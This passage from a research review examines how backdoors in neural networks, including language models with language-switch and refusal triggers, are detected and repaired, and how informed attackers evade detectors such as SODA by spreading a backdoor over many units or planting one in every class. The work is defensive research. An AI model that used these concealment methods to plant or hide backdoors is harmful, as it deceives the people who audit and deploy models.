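Single heads can matter more in other models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made individual heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding words instead of zeroing them. Doing this to one head in a critical layer lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

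Removing heads can also damage normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied Gaperon, a family of models that switch from English to another language when given a trigger. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Of the heads in either set, 18% to 43% were in both. A defender who removed all the trigger heads would therefore remove some that the model needs for ordinary text.

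Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller targets in the same models. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. They then tested whether features that detected the trigger also controlled the switch of language, and often they did not. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, two types of autoencoder both produced features that detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French answers by up to 79 points with the first type, but by at most 6 points with the second. A defender who chose features by how well they detect the trigger could easily pick ones that do little to repair the model.

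### When is a backdoor repaired?

Most of these backdoor repairs aim to lower the attack success rate. A repair must do this, but the rate can fall without the model returning to normal.

For the fixed-refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." If the repaired model says "We are sorry" instead, it still refuses a harmless request, but the attack counts as a failure. Removing heads from Llama-2 can cause this change in wording, so the fall in attack success rate from 100% to 70% may overstate how much the repair achieved.

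The measure for harmful requests has a different problem, which is that it only checks for refusal phrases. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would have an attack success rate of zero, and nonsense without a refusal phrase would count as a successful attack. They don't report how well the models answered ordinary requests after the attention heads were removed, so removing them could do a lot of damage without affecting the attack success rate.

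Image classifiers can fail in the same way. Suppose a repaired model sees 100 green cars and labels 40 as cars and 60 as trucks. Its attack success rate is zero because it labels none as frogs, but it still gets most of them wrong. A better measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered inputs after repair}}{\text{accuracy on comparable clean inputs after repair}} .$$

If the model labels 90% of other cars correctly, recovery is 40/90, or 44%. For an added pattern, the comparable inputs are the same images without the pattern. Overall accuracy should be reported alongside recovery, because a repair that reduced accuracy on both kinds of input to the same low level would have a recovery of 100%.

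Neither CARE's nor SODA's published results include accuracy on triggered inputs. SODA's repair does train the network to give reconstructed triggered images their correct labels, but CARE's search rewards any label other than the target class, so a triggered stop sign counts as repaired even if the network now gives it another wrong label.

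## Do the rankings hold when the model was trained to mislead them?

Ordinary faults, such as a network treating men and women differently, arise by accident during training, so nobody has tried to hide the units responsible. A backdoor, however, may come from someone who controlled the training, knows the published detectors and can keep adjusting the network until no unit stands out.

Sun and colleagues designed SODA against a weaker attacker, who can change some training labels but can't access the model and doesn't know its architecture. But their defender receives a finished network from a third party, who may have controlled everything about how it was made. Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator planted the backdoor.

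Even this attacker can't falsify the result of an intervention, which measures how the network responds. But the attacker can influence whether the effects measured on clean images identify the units that the trigger uses. Each ranking relies on an assumption about those units.

| Ranking or rule | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Its units are unusually quiet on clean images |
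| Leave-one-out on clean images | Its units are active enough on clean images to register |
| SODA's offset in the last hidden layer | The weights to the target class differ from those to other classes |
| Pruning by trigger-activated change | A few units carry it, and normal predictions can do without them |

The last assumption is convenient for the defender, but nothing in the network's arithmetic requires it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write down what a trigger has to achieve in the last hidden layer. Suppose class $j$ leads the target class $t$ by $m_j$ on a clean image, and the trigger changes the activation of unit $i$ by $\delta_i$. Leaving out the safety margin they add, the attack succeeds if

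$$\sum_i (w_{ti} - w_{ji})\, \delta_i > m_j \quad \text{for every other class } j .$$

A backdoor trigger changes the prediction if its total effect across units exceeds the original class's lead over the target class. If the lead is 10 and the trigger's total effect is 20, one unit can supply all of it, or 500 units can supply 0.04 each. Deleting the 50 largest contributors would disable the one-unit backdoor but leave the 500-unit one with an effect of 18, which still exceeds the lead.

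### SODA against an informed attacker

Sun and colleagues tested SODA against an attacker who knows how it works and controls the training. They planted the backdoor from their running example, which turns an 8 on a blue background into a 3, in nine new digit classifiers. During training, a penalty pushed the network towards making every image's activations in the last dense layer equally similar to the average for its batch. The strength of the penalty ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the rest of the training objective rewarded correct labels.

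| Strength of penalty | SODA's verdict | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Found the backdoor | 98.1–98.7% | 92–97% |
| 0.7 | Found the backdoor | 76.6% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Missed it | 21.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Missed it | 11.2% | 100% |

The two models that SODA missed were useless as classifiers. A network that predicts "3" for every image would have an accuracy of about 10% and an attack success rate of 100%, which is close to the figures in the last row. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't evade SODA without badly damaging accuracy.

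That is true of this penalty, but it acts on activations, and SODA's scores in the last hidden layer probably depend only on weights. A network can also satisfy the penalty with a distinct activation pattern for each of the ten digits, as long as each pattern is equally similar to the average. This may be why accuracy stayed normal up to a penalty strength of 0.6. If so, the penalty put little pressure on whatever made class 3 stand out. The test also covers only one dataset, one architecture and one pair of classes, with a single model at each strength.

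### A backdoor in every class

Berta and colleagues objected that an attacker might counter SODA's comparison of classes by planting a backdoor in every class. In the digit example, class 3 stood out because its correlation was 0.45 when the median was 0.68. If backdoors lowered all ten correlations by the same amount, the median would fall by that amount too. The distances from it wouldn't change, so every class would keep the anomaly index it had in a clean model.

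In Berta and colleagues' test, described earlier, SODA did much worse with ten backdoors than with one on models with the stronger adversarial training. On standard models, SODA was already close to guessing, so the direct evidence comes from one set of 14 backdoored models.

Other detectors that compare classes have the same weakness. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse classified models with several target classes as clean because no class had an unusually small trigger. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single outlying class and leave multiple target classes to future work.

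However, more backdoors also mean a bigger change to the network. Berta and colleagues concentrated on single-class attacks because they expected these to change the model least and so be hardest to detect. A detector can benefit from the bigger change if it doesn't compare the classes with each other. *DeBackdoor* (2025) evaluates each class separately and reports perfect detection of attacks that give every class its own target. In its tests, the older detectors also tended to improve as the number of triggers in a model grew, since finding any one trigger is enough.

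Yu and colleagues compare the suspect model with clean models instead. Their detector calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from the last layer's weights and biases, then checks whether the resulting scores resemble the average for clean models of the same design. It detected all 120 models in which every class was a target. But to set it up, they trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, far more than most people who download a classifier could train.

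Yu and colleagues also tried the method without reference models, by comparing the models in a mostly clean collection with one another. With three backdoored models for each combination of architecture and dataset, it found 51 of the 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean models. This version would suit a platform that hosts many similar models, although Yu and colleagues don't report testing it on every-class backdoors.

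Comparing classes can fail even when there is only one backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that a clean class may look extreme because it is easy to recognise, while a weak trigger may leave the target class looking normal. To correct for this, the paper uses a few clean images to suppress each class's own features during the measurement. A normal class should then lose most of its score, while a target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

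### Backdoors hidden in activations or weights

A backdoor that is hard to detect from a model's activations may still be detectable from its weights. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on 44 models backdoored with an attack designed to make triggered and clean images hard to tell apart by their activations, and it detected all 44.

Even without concealment, though, backdoors don't always affect the weights in the same way. In one 18-layer network, the target class's weights had a normal median, but its bias was the largest of any class. A bias isn't part of any hidden unit, so no unit score could have reflected it. On CIFAR-10, the best single statistic identified the target class in only 67% of models, compared with 94% on traffic signs. Yu and colleagues combine many statistics for this reason.

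They then tested two attackers who know the detector and keep the signs it looks for out of the last layer, one more strictly than the other. The first column of results is for ordinary attacks with one target class.

| | Ordinary attacks | Milder concealment | Stricter concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 65% | 12% |
| Detected, traffic signs | 98% | 57% | 3% |
| Accuracy lost (points) | – | 1.2–1.4 | 2.3–2.7 |
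| Attack success lost (points) | – | 2.2–2.7 | 7.9–9.4 |

This loss of one to three points of accuracy is much smaller than SODA's test suggested. It wouldn't alert a defender who has no clean copy for comparison, and it is about as large as the average loss from SODA's own repairs. Yu and colleagues didn't test SODA, but similar concealment could defeat it too if its scores depend only on the same layer's weights.

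They concede that an attacker with full knowledge can easily evade their detector, but reply that the attacker loses some performance by doing so and that defenders would then have to inspect other layers. Inspecting other layers may not be easy, since SODA missed backdoors in earlier layers even in models that hadn't been trained to evade it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested the assumption that a few units carry the backdoor. For ten existing attacks, they used the real trigger to rank units by trigger-activated change, then switched off the top ones. For every attack, there was a cut-off at which this removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The assumption therefore held for these attacks, which were not designed to break it.

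They then built an attack that spreads the backdoor over many units, and tested it and 12 existing attacks against four pruning and five fine-tuning defences. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, for five of the attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had altered 5% of the training images.

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100 | 34 | 30 |
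| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 99 | 3 | 2 |
| Adap-blend (hidden in activations) | 100 | 66 | 33 |
| Narcissus (training labels left correct) | 100 | 85 | 64 |
| Spread over many units | 98 | 92 | 93 |

Before any defence, the spread-out backdoor left clean accuracy at 93.4%, about the same as the other attacks did. Xu and colleagues trained 20 models with this backdoor at each of three poisoning rates, and none of five detectors flagged more than a quarter of the models at any rate.

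When Xu and colleagues pruned the units with the largest trigger-activated change, clean accuracy fell, so even knowing the trigger didn't let them separate the backdoor's units from those needed for normal predictions. This is a serious problem for any repair that deletes single units, whichever score chooses them, but it is less decisive for repairs that adjust weights. A ranking that also included each unit's weight to the target class might have done better. The tests didn't include SODA, CARE, or any influence estimate.

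The same kind of concealment helped several existing attacks survive one pruning defence, but made little difference to three attacks with faint triggers. Xu and colleagues suspect that a faint trigger needs a few strong units to work. That can't be a general rule, because their own trigger is also nearly invisible.

Their nearest test to a semantic backdoor used a small picture of a car pasted into the image as the trigger. After one pruning defence, this attack still succeeded 71% to 100% of the time. A fine-tuning method that limits unusually large weights reduced the success rate to between 7% and 31%. Natural features might therefore be harder to conceal in this way, although a pasted picture is still an added pattern, unlike the colour of a car.

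### How demanding are the usual tests?

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These figures don't measure how well the attacker was chosen, so a test like SODA's would count even though its penalty may have missed what SODA measures.

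The other conditions were often easy too. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million images. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how hard the attacks were to notice. Iwahana and colleagues' main tests fit this pattern, using six attacks published by 2021, each with one target class.

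Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, applying 15 defences to five attacks on three datasets and four architectures. Several defences that worked on digits failed on ImageNet-1K, where they either left the backdoor working or destroyed the classifier's accuracy. Only one kept accuracy high (roughly 66% to 80%) while holding attack success to about 1%. That method filters the data before training, so it can't help someone who receives a model that is already trained.

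Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings on every dataset, and they accept that this probably understated how well several of the defences can work. They also tested only a small fraction of the published defences, all on images.
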